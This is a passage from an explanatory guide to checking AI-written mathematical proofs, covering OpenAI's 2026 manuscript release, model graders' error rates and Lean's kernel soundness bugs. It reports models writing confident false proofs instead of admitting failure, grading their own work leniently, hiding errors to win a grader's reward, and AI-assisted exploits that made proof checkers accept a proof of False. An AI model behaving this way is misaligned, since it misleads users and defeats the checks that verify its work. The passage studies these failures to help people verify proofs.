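Those scores went out of date within months. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI ran the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or tools, and that three former medallists graded its proofs independently. Google DeepMind reported the same score for its own system, but the olympiad's coordinators had marked those proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that a start-up called Harmonic posted formal proofs instead.

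Former medallists are competent judges, and OpenAI's claim may well be right, but the official mark is better evidence because a company that chooses its own graders also chooses whether to announce the result. Even an official mark covers only the text of the proofs, not how much computing went into them or how many attempts the developers discarded. Later reports tend to omit such distinctions. By February 2026, The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* described OpenAI's internal test simply as a gold medal at the olympiad.

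That article's main subject is First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Eleven mathematicians assembled it to test whether models could find proofs they couldn't have read. In the organisers' own trials, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs of all ten, but expert reviewers accepted only two. The sample is small, but nobody had filtered the output first, so it resembles what a person gets by asking a model a hard question.

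OpenAI also ran an unreleased model on the ten problems. The company first thought that at least five of the attempts were probably correct, then raised the number to six. It returned to five after experts looked further, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one of the proofs the company had been confident in was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review".

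The organisers restricted a second round, in June 2026, to publicly available models. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university groups took part. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best performances were still improving. The same models also produced much worthless text, which people had to sift through to find the good proofs.

### The release of 6 October 2026

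OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had given the cost of each solved problem, under $2,000, but not the number of problems on which it had spent that much without solving them.

On 6 October OpenAI released far more, putting 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in a public repository and grouping them into 372 "result families". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can hold a principal result together with its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts is not the number of discoveries. This time OpenAI also said it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written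 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the manuscripts it judged significant enough.

Most results came from one fixed procedure and took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability, and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but did not publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His warning concerns how the model found the proofs, and readers can still check the proofs themselves.

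Some of the manuscripts come with formal proofs in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI claims to have formalised 300 main results. The two figures agree if each manuscript counts as one main result, since 300 out of 719 is 41.7%. But 300 would be 81% of the 372 families, so the percentage depends on which total is used.

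OpenAI made the first corrections within a day. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Retraction Watch reports that the company also revised 14 others, with "proof repairs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies" and one update to an obsolete citation. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports OpenAI's statement that its internal audit found the problems, while an Infobae report drawing on Scientific American credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

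Trying small cases is a good way to catch sign errors when the formula is simple enough to compute. The earlier factorisation of f(40 + k²) used the expression (k² + 41)² − k². If the minus sign between the squares had been written as a plus, substituting k = 1 would reveal the mistake, because it would give 42² + 1 = 1765 instead of the correct value, f(41) = 1763. In research mathematics the objects are often too complicated to compute even in the smallest case, so a reader has to check the signs line by line.

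Alex Townsend of Cornell University wasn't surprised that one mistake had spread through several manuscripts. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he argues that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Sutherland expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors that may be serious, and he worries most about the majority without Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven notable, and only one had a Lean verification. Even as a share of the seven, that is well below the overall figure of 42%, which is therefore a poor guide to any one subject.

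Endorsements of the release need to be read as carefully as citations. An independent panel of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, advised OpenAI on how to publish. Engadget wrote that this advisory group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports the panel's position that its participation does not validate the results.

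### What a count of corrections can show

Of the 722 manuscripts, three (0.4%) were withdrawn and 14 were revised, for a total of 17 (2.4%). Both percentages depend on how carefully anyone had read the manuscripts in the first day, so neither is the collection's error rate. Nobody has published what share of the faulty manuscripts that reading caught. If it caught half, 34 manuscripts were faulty, or about 5%, and if it caught a tenth, 170 were, or 24%.

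The number of errors found so far is therefore a lower bound on the total. Among the 17, the three withdrawals trace back to a single mistake, and some of the revisions only made hypotheses clearer. Lee writes that several of the amended papers had contained mistakes that invalidated their results, but the published counts don't show how many.

Specialists could get a better estimate by reading a random sample of manuscripts in full. Buzzard's thirty manuscripts aren't suitable for this because he chose them by field and his reported remarks are more about their importance than their correctness.

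Pólya described another method in a note on proofreading. Two people read the same text independently. If the first finds A errors, the second finds B, and C errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is A × B / C. The second reader caught C of the A errors the first reader found, which suggests that the second reader catches a share C/A of all errors. If A is 12, B is 10 and C is 6, the estimate is 20. Together the readers have found 16, so about four remain. The method assumes that every error is equally easy to spot. The estimate is too low when both readers miss subtle errors, which are the main concern in a polished proof.

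Another difficulty is that OpenAI chose which results to release. It posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 families, or about 9% if each family corresponds to one problem. The rest include problems the model failed to solve (thousands, according to OpenAI) and may include solved problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish.

Suppose a model writes a confident proof for each of 4,000 problems, and 1,000 of the proofs are correct. The developer checks them, keeps the interesting ones that seem sound, and releases 350 correct proofs and 22 wrong ones. The release is 94% correct, but someone who gives the same model a similar problem, without the developer's filter, has a one in four chance of getting a correct proof.

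A model that says when it can't solve a problem leaves its user with much less checking to do than one that writes a false proof every time, as the systems in the first First Proof trials came close to doing. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI also published the failed attempts, readers could see whether the model admitted failure or wrote false proofs, which they can't tell from the number of problems posed.

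### Correct proofs and readable ones

Many complaints about the October release concerned the writing. Lee says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he looked at, and noted that they were better at citing other people's work. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data.

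The proofs may still be correct, but readers can't confirm that without a lot of work, so such a manuscript should count as unchecked. So should a proof that outsiders aren't allowed to see. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so everyone else has only the company's word that the proof works.

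The opposite mistake is to trust a proof because it reads well. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of proofs separately from their correctness, using 382 competition problems with known answers. They compared two models only on problems that both had solved with a complete justification, because models that failed often wrote elegant-looking but incorrect proofs that would have scored well for style.

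The researchers measure conciseness by having a strong model shorten each proof as far as it can without changing the argument, then dividing the original word count by the new one. Solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions, so a typical 700-word proof could have been cut to 200. The researchers also measure how much calculation a proof involves, how hard its ideas are to follow, how much a model varies its methods, and whether it can use a method on request. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and used the least calculation, and GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested method.

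The most accurate models also had the top rating on four of the five measures, but across all the models most measures were only weakly related to accuracy. GLM-5, for example, was reasonably accurate but scored low on most of them. A language model graded the solutions as correct or incorrect. GPT-5.4 rechecked 200 of its verdicts, people settled the disagreements, and 93.5% of those verdicts turned out to be right. Some of the "correct" proofs were therefore probably wrong, but too few to explain why style and accuracy were so weakly related.

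The question about squares shows how two correct proofs can differ in value. The repaired version works, but it depends on thirteen separate values and gives no hint of why 43 behaves differently from 41. Another proof calls the square m² and multiplies everything by four, which leads to

(2m − 2n − 1)(2m + 2n + 1) = 163.

Since 163 is prime, the factors must be 1 and 163, so m = 41 and n = 40, and no small cases need separate checking. The proof also explains the result, because it shows that the solutions come from the factorizations of the right-hand side. With 43 in place of 41, the right-hand side becomes 171, which is 1 × 171, 3 × 57 or 9 × 19, and these give the three solutions n = 42, 13 and 2.

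It is often worth asking a model for a second proof by a different method, or for a fuller account of the difficult step. Petrov and colleagues found that prompts could make proofs more concise, less laborious or easier to follow, but that correctness often fell moderately. Because the clearer version is a new text, the reader has to check all of it, from the statement onwards.

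## Using a second model as the checker

Checking a proof line by line can take a specialist hours. A model grader, a language model that judges whether an argument is correct, returns a verdict for well under a dollar. That verdict is only a plausible argument that the proof is correct, and its weight depends on how often the grader passes wrong proofs and fails correct ones.

### Setting up a grader

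A grader needs a rubric that defines what counts as correct. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) ask graders only whether a proof is correct or incorrect. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system with two rubrics. While the system is searching for a proof, its graders give 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. To choose among finished proofs, they list the milestones a full solution must reach and award up to seven points, as olympiad markers do.

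A reference solution helps a grader less than one might expect. When Dekoninck and colleagues supplied one, their graders' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and the gains were not statistically significant. This is encouraging for anyone checking a proof of a new result, which has no reference solution, although the test used competition problems.

A grader's answers vary from run to run, so developers often run it several times and combine the votes. They may follow the majority or require a unanimous vote to pass a proof. Requiring unanimity passes fewer invalid proofs, but also fewer valid ones.

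The most useful requirement is that the grader quote the first faulty step and say why it fails. If it answers only "incorrect" to the earlier faulty proof that n² + n + 41 is a square only at n = 40, it has given the reader an opinion. If it quotes "Clearly it is smaller than (n + 2)²" and adds that at n = 0 the two values are 41 and 4, the reader can confirm in seconds that the step is wrong, without trusting the grader. When the grader reports no error, the reader can check that verdict only by reading the proof.

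### What a pass is worth

A grader's true acceptance rate is the share of correct proofs that it passes, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong proofs that it passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's proofs are correct and that a grader passes 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it passes 570 of the 600 correct ones and 80 of the 400 wrong ones. A proof that passes is therefore correct with probability

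0.57 / (0.57 + 0.08) = 0.57 / 0.65 ≈ 88%.

Another grader with the same rates can then check the proofs that the first one passed. If its mistakes are independent of the first grader's, it passes about 542 of the 570 correct proofs and 16 of the 80 wrong ones, and the probability that a proof passed by both is correct rises to 97%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it passes all 80 wrong proofs, and the probability stays at 88%. If it passes half of the 80, the probability is 93%.

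The same calculation is shorter in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate, here 95/20 = 4.75. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 7.1 to 1, which is the same 88%.

The share of proofs that are correct to begin with matters as much as the grader. In First Proof's opening trials on research problems, expert reviewers accepted two proofs out of ten. If 20% of proofs are correct, then out of 1,000 proofs the invented grader passes 190 correct ones and 160 wrong ones, so a proof that passes has only a 54% chance of being correct.

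### How close graders come to people

Measuring a grader's real rates requires proofs that somebody has already judged. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems, most at school level. Over four weeks, thirteen judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect and gave their reasons. They found 43% of the proofs correct.

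Only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions included a statement that the model that wrote it could not solve the problem. A correct final answer was also a poor guide to whether the proof was correct, especially for OpenAI's o3, whose score fell by almost 30 points when the proof had to be right as well as the answer, compared with only 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

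0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5%. For much of the project, the judges also saw a list of possible problems in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. This could have pulled their marks towards the model's opinion, but their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly after the lists were introduced.

The researchers then tested graders on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the human mark on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% when it took the majority of five votes. Given margins of error of about three points, that is level with the agreement between two people. GPT-4.1 agreed on 61.4%, which is below the 64% that a grader would have scored by rejecting every proof, since only 36% were correct.

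These accuracy figures don't determine the false acceptance rate. On a single pass, GPT-5 disagreed with the judges on 10.7% of the proofs. Its false acceptance rate could be anywhere from zero, if it wrongly failed all of those proofs, to about 17% (0.107/0.64), if it wrongly passed all of them.

Taking the majority of five GPT-5 votes raised agreement by only 1.5 points. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent from one run to the next, the majority would almost always be right, and agreement would reach about 95%, the limit set by the judges' own errors. The small gain suggests that GPT-5 mostly repeated its mistakes.

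Graders that do well on one kind of mathematics may do worse on another. GPT-5's grading accuracy fell to 83.6% on 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%.

Price is still a strong argument for using graders. Grading the 292 proofs with GPT-5 cost $117.77, or about 40 cents a proof. Qwen3-235B, an open model, reached 81.8% accuracy for just over a cent a proof.

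### Finding the first faulty line

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use a program instead of human judges to decide which proofs are valid. Their proofs are in propositional logic, which combines unspecified statements A, B and C with "and", "or", "not" and "if", so subject matter cannot influence the verdict. The checking task has 300 proofs, half of them correct. Language models wrote most of them, and the errors in those are the models' own. A theorem prover wrote the other 38, and the researchers planted errors in some of those. A grader gets credit for rejecting a proof only if it also reports the proof's first error.

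Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 94% on the full task and 97% on verdicts alone. Whenever Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 correctly rejected a proof, it also located the first error. GPT-4o scored 23% on the full task and 51% on verdicts alone, which is no better than chance.

The totals limit what each model's false acceptance rate could have been. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about nine wrong verdicts, so it accepted at most about 6% of the wrong proofs. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of the 300 proofs, or about 252. Only 150 were correct, so it must have accepted at least about 102 of the 150 wrong ones, or roughly two-thirds. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 proofs, so its false acceptance rate was at most 6%. But it also accepted at most 6% of the correct proofs, so its rejection of a proof was almost no evidence that the proof was wrong.

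Individual verdicts were also inconsistent. GPT-5 objected to a malformed assumption in one proof and accepted the same mistake in another. Some models rejected their own correct proofs. One of GPT-4.1's error reports was a long discussion that concluded the proof was correct. It is therefore useful to read the objection as well as the verdict. With some of the weaker models, length can also help identify mistaken objections. DeepSeek-V3's mistaken objections averaged 424 characters, compared with 281 for its sound ones.

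Most of these proofs are short, with a median of 29 lines. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also gave four leading models 50 proofs that were 720 to 987 lines long. Nine of the proofs contained a single planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting 69% of its verdicts right, but a grader that answered "correct" every time would have scored 82%. For a long proof, it may be better to submit one lemma at a time and check separately that the lemmas fit together.

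### Proofs of false theorems

Any proof of a false statement must be wrong, so false statements are a convenient test of whether models notice errors. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) took problems from 2025 competitions and had a language model use the official solutions to turn them into plausible false statements. An olympiad medallist then refined or discarded the results, leaving 504. One original problem is to find all functions f, defined on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ upwards, that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The altered version is to prove that a nonzero function of this kind exists, although none does.

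Of the ten models tested, GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it had solved the original problem and 47.7% when it had not. Models are therefore less likely to catch a false claim when the mathematics is hard for them, which is also when the reader most needs help.

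The rates rose by up to 15.6 points when the researchers edited the conversation so that the false theorem appeared to be the model's own suggestion. This is a reason to grade the proof in a fresh conversation that gives no hint of who wrote it.

Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write four answers to each false problem and pick the best, which lowered its rate of false proofs by only 8.6 points. The rate would have fallen much further if the model had always picked a sound answer when it had written one, but it often picked a false proof instead.

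Telling a model to check the statement before proving it helped more, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 points. But much of the improvement came from answers that proved the original, true theorem without mentioning the change. Someone who didn't compare the two statements could mistake such an answer for a proof of the false one.

Later tests use research mathematics. *BrokenArXiv*, a benchmark described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), contains claims from the abstracts of recent papers, altered so that they are false if the paper is right. Models are asked to prove them. A model could do well on such a test by refusing every request. *Euston* (2026) prevents this by using 200 true and 200 false statements, so a model that always refuses scores 50%.

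A reader can run a small version of the test by asking for a proof of the claim in one conversation and a proof of its negation in another. If the model confidently offers both, at least one proof is wrong, and the model's approval of either should count for little.

### Errors that graders share

The evidence that models go easy on their own proofs is mixed. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured leniency directly, by comparing how often a model passed its own wrong proofs and another model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its own 10 points less often, and o3 passed its own 33 points more often. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample was small, so o3's leniency could well be real. Outside mathematics, *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions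 about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after allowing for each model's general leniency. Overall, using a different model as the grader is safer.

Moshkov and colleagues show how much using a different grader can help. They compared three versions of one Nvidia model on 300 proofs: the general release, a version fine-tuned on written proofs and gradings, and a version trained further by reinforcement learning. Each version voted eight times. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 decided which proofs counted as correct. The last column below gives the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a proof is correct.

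| Grader | Votes needed | True acceptance | False acceptance | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 77.2% | 31.6% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuned + reinforcement learning | 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 17 |
| Fine-tuned + reinforcement learning | 14 of 16 | 40.6% | 17.0% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned + reinforcement learning | 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 2.7 |

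On its own, the fine-tuned version passed eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them. But requiring both versions to accept a proof also meant rejecting four-fifths of the correct ones. A system that can keep searching for proofs can tolerate this, but a reader with a single proof can infer little from a rejection under such a strict rule. The figures have wide margins of error and come from a set with many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so they don't transfer directly to other work.

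One wrong proof got all 24 votes from the three versions, although a counterexample refutes its result. The outside jury caught that error but missed others. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official markers gave the Nvidia system 30 points out of 42, enough for gold. Its own graders and the outside jury both put the total at about 32, and the extra points all came from two proofs that the official markers had given one point each. The jury's models come from three different companies, so choosing a grader from another company doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent.

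### Proofs that suit the grader

Developers also use graders to choose among several attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then choose one. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by verdict or by score raised this to about 36%, and comparing the proofs in pairs raised it to 47%. In the most thorough version, o4-mini compared every pair, and the researchers gave each proof a rating r such that

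P(proof i beats proof j) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ)),

with the ratings chosen to fit the observed results as well as possible. The gain is large, but the chosen proof was still wrong more often than not.

A pass is also weaker evidence of correctness when the attempt was chosen from several. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem it can't solve, and the invented grader passes each wrong attempt with probability 20%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Someone who sees only a passing attempt, and doesn't know about the other nine, may think it is 88% likely to be correct.

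The danger increases when a model revises its proof in response to the grader's objections, or when developers train it on the grader's verdicts, because hiding an error can earn the same reward as repairing it. Such training can still produce better proofs. In the Nvidia project, the marks GPT-5.5 gave to proofs on a separate set of problems rose along with the training reward, although GPT-5.5 may miss some of the same errors as the training grader. A sensible precaution is to reserve one grader for the finished proof and use it only once.

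### When a model rejects a proof

Monash mathematician Melissa Lee reports in Information Age that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. It called the result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should circulate as a proof "without a complete expert audit". This shows that a model can reject the work of another model from the same company, but not that the result is wrong. Lee does not name the result, give her prompt or report which step Sol flagged. Sol may have found a real gap, but its verdict may also reflect the manuscript's poor writing, or the fact that most claimed solutions to famous problems fail.

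Even a good grader rejects some correct proofs. With the invented numbers, it rejects 30 correct proofs and 320 wrong ones, so a rejected proof still has about a 9% chance of being correct. For Sol, the chance depends on its acceptance rates for research papers, which we can't learn from one verdict. The natural follow-up is to ask which line fails and why, so that a specialist can check that line first.

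## Having a proof assistant check the proof

A proof assistant checks a proof by a fixed procedure, so the result doesn't depend on whether a reader or a second model finds the argument convincing. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant for work with language models. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended. Mathematicians later adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review.

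### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Everything in Lean has a type. The number 41 has the type ℕ, the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. Third Bit's *Proofs*, a Lean tutorial, calls this expressing facts as types and proofs as values. To prove 1 + 1 = 2, one writes an expression, or term, whose type is the statement `1 + 1 = 2`. A false statement is also a type, but it has no members, so "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" is a well-formed Lean statement even though nobody can write a term that proves it.

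A proof of "P implies Q", written P → Q, is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The following theorem chains two implications together:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) (f : P → Q) (g : Q → R) : P → R := by
  intro p
  exact g (f p)
```

The first line states the theorem. P, Q and R can be any statements (`Prop` is the type of all statements), f is a proof that P implies Q, and g is a proof that Q implies R. The claim, after the last colon outside the brackets, is that P implies R.

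The other two lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a term. `intro p` introduces p as an assumed proof of P. `exact g (f p)` supplies the result of applying f to p and then applying g. Together they build the term `fun p => g (f p)`, the function that takes p to g(f(p)).

Lean passes this term to its kernel, the small part of the program that decides whether a proof is valid, and the kernel works out the term's type. Since p proves P and f turns proofs of P into proofs of Q, `f p` proves Q. Since g turns proofs of Q into proofs of R, `g (f p)` proves R. The whole function therefore has type P → R, which matches the claim, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the last line were `exact g p`, Lean would report an error, because g needs a proof of Q and p is a proof of P.

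Tactics can do much bigger jobs. The earlier factorisation of f(40 + k²) left the reader to multiply out the brackets, and Mathlib's `ring` tactic does that automatically:

```
theorem euler_squares (k : ℤ) :
    (40 + k^2)^2 + (40 + k^2) + 41 = (k^2 - k + 41) * (k^2 + k + 41) := by
  ring
```

`ring` produces a term that justifies the expansion from the basic laws of arithmetic. Nobody has to trust `ring`, because if it made a mistake, the kernel would find that the term had the wrong type. Some tactics leave more work to the kernel. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a university course, contrasts `simp`, which writes out long chains of equalities, with `decide`, which builds a tiny term and has the kernel do the computation.

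Lean's kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *The State of Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026). Everything else in Lean only produces terms for the kernel to check. Checking a million-line proof therefore depends on a program short enough for a specialist to read.

### Axioms and the "sorry" placeholder

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, such as 1 and 13 on a 12-hour clock. `Classical.choice` picks a member of any type that has one, without specifying which. Lean's library uses it to prove that every statement is either true or false, which proofs by contradiction often rely on.

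Users can add their own axioms, including false ones, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from them. They can also write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished, and Lean will compile the file with a warning. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for programmers, begins with a theorem that 2 = 2 whose entire proof is `sorry`.

The command `#print axioms` exposes both problems. It lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used in its lemmas. The lecture explains that `sorry` appears in the list because it is a term, which Lean calls `sorryAx`. A list with only the three standard axioms means the proof has no `sorry` and no extra assumption, provided the list comes from a program that the proof's author couldn't tamper with.

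### Why the author makes no difference to the kernel

The kernel receives a term and a type, with no information about who wrote them. A model can pass a model grader by writing fluently, citing an impressive theorem or calling a step obvious, but it can't pass the kernel that way. The language model and the checker are both computer programs, but they have little in common, so using one to check the other isn't circular. A language model is statistical, whereas the Hindustan Times article calls Lean's checker "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless".

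Who wrote a proof does affect how carefully one has to run the check. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to produce a term that the kernel accepts only because of a flaw. A model rewarded for every accepted proof could find such a term by trying many approaches. A Lean file can also run code while it compiles, so a malicious file could interfere with the program checking it.

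So far this danger is mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had seen publicity stunts, but no AI agent that tried to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. It is still sensible to check machine-written code as if it had been written to deceive, because the extra checks take far less work than reading the proof.

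### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

On 12 November 2026 the number theorist Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on the Xena blog, a guide to assessing that claim. He asks whether the Lean statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a flaw in Lean. He stresses that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the papers OpenAI released in October, although he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

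Only a person can check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Someone who knows both Lean and the subject has to compare the statement, and every definition it depends on, with that claim. The kernel can't detect a mistranslation because the paper isn't part of its input.

Somebody has to build the code to find out whether it compiles, preferably in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the code can't damage the rest of the machine. This can take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make claims about the code until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which he could compile it.

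Lean code that compiles may not prove what it appears to prove. Authors can define their own names and notation, so a theorem that seems to be about primes could use `Prime` to mean "greater than 1". A tool called comparator guards against this. The user writes a short "challenge" file that states the theorem without proof and imports only trusted libraries. Comparator builds the challenge and the author's solution in separate sandboxes, exports both in a form the kernel can read, and checks that the two statements match exactly. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, then runs the kernel on the proof.

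According to Lean's page on comparator, these guarantees hold only if the sandbox has no bug that lets a process escape, the user isn't running the tool with administrator privileges, and the Lean kernel is correct. With nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct.

Buzzard's last question is about that condition, and the way to answer it is to export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers. The exported file contains the terms but none of the code that built them, so nothing in it can interfere with the checker.

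### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A single one is enough to make the checker accept any statement. In Lean, every statement follows from one called `False`, which has no proof, so anyone who gets the kernel to accept a proof of `False` can "prove" both a conjecture and its negation.

Breitner writes that people had found very few such bugs over many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) announced the fix in the release notes for version 4.32.1 on 22 July. Comparator was not vulnerable to this bug. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways of getting bad proofs accepted.

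The next bug was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`, and the Lean kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

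De Moura explained the bug in a postmortem, which the Tildes forum user skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug concerned inductive types, which a Lean user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because the trees appear inside another type, the list. The kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees". If the outer type has a parameter that none of its parts mention, that parameter disappears from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the Lean user had supplied for it. The user could put an ill-formed expression there and use it to derive `False`.

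Lean's ordinary front end does check that expression, so the trick works only for code that sends the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers posted a fix within an hour and a new release the same day. De Moura says the error was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic.

The proof had also passed an old version of nanoda because of a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's developer had fixed a week earlier. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that the Lean kernel skipped. Kumar thinks the timing was coincidental but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find bugs like these had simply become available.

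Exporting the proof did not protect against the bug this time, because the flaw was in the definition itself and remained after the export. According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the bug could be exploited even through comparator, and people who check untrusted proofs should update nanoda as well.

In January, de Moura had argued that a bug affecting several kernels at once is very unlikely, which is right for accidental errors. The argument is less reassuring when someone designs a proof to pass particular checkers, since they can look for a separate hole in each. A bug can also be copied from one checker to another. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's.

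More flaws turned up afterwards. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that earned the check marks Lean gives a finished proof. The security firm found the flaw in September while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review. The flaw is in a function that extracts substrings, not in the kernel, and affects every stable version up to 4.33.1. Check marks in an editor are therefore weak evidence if the code comes from an untrusted source.

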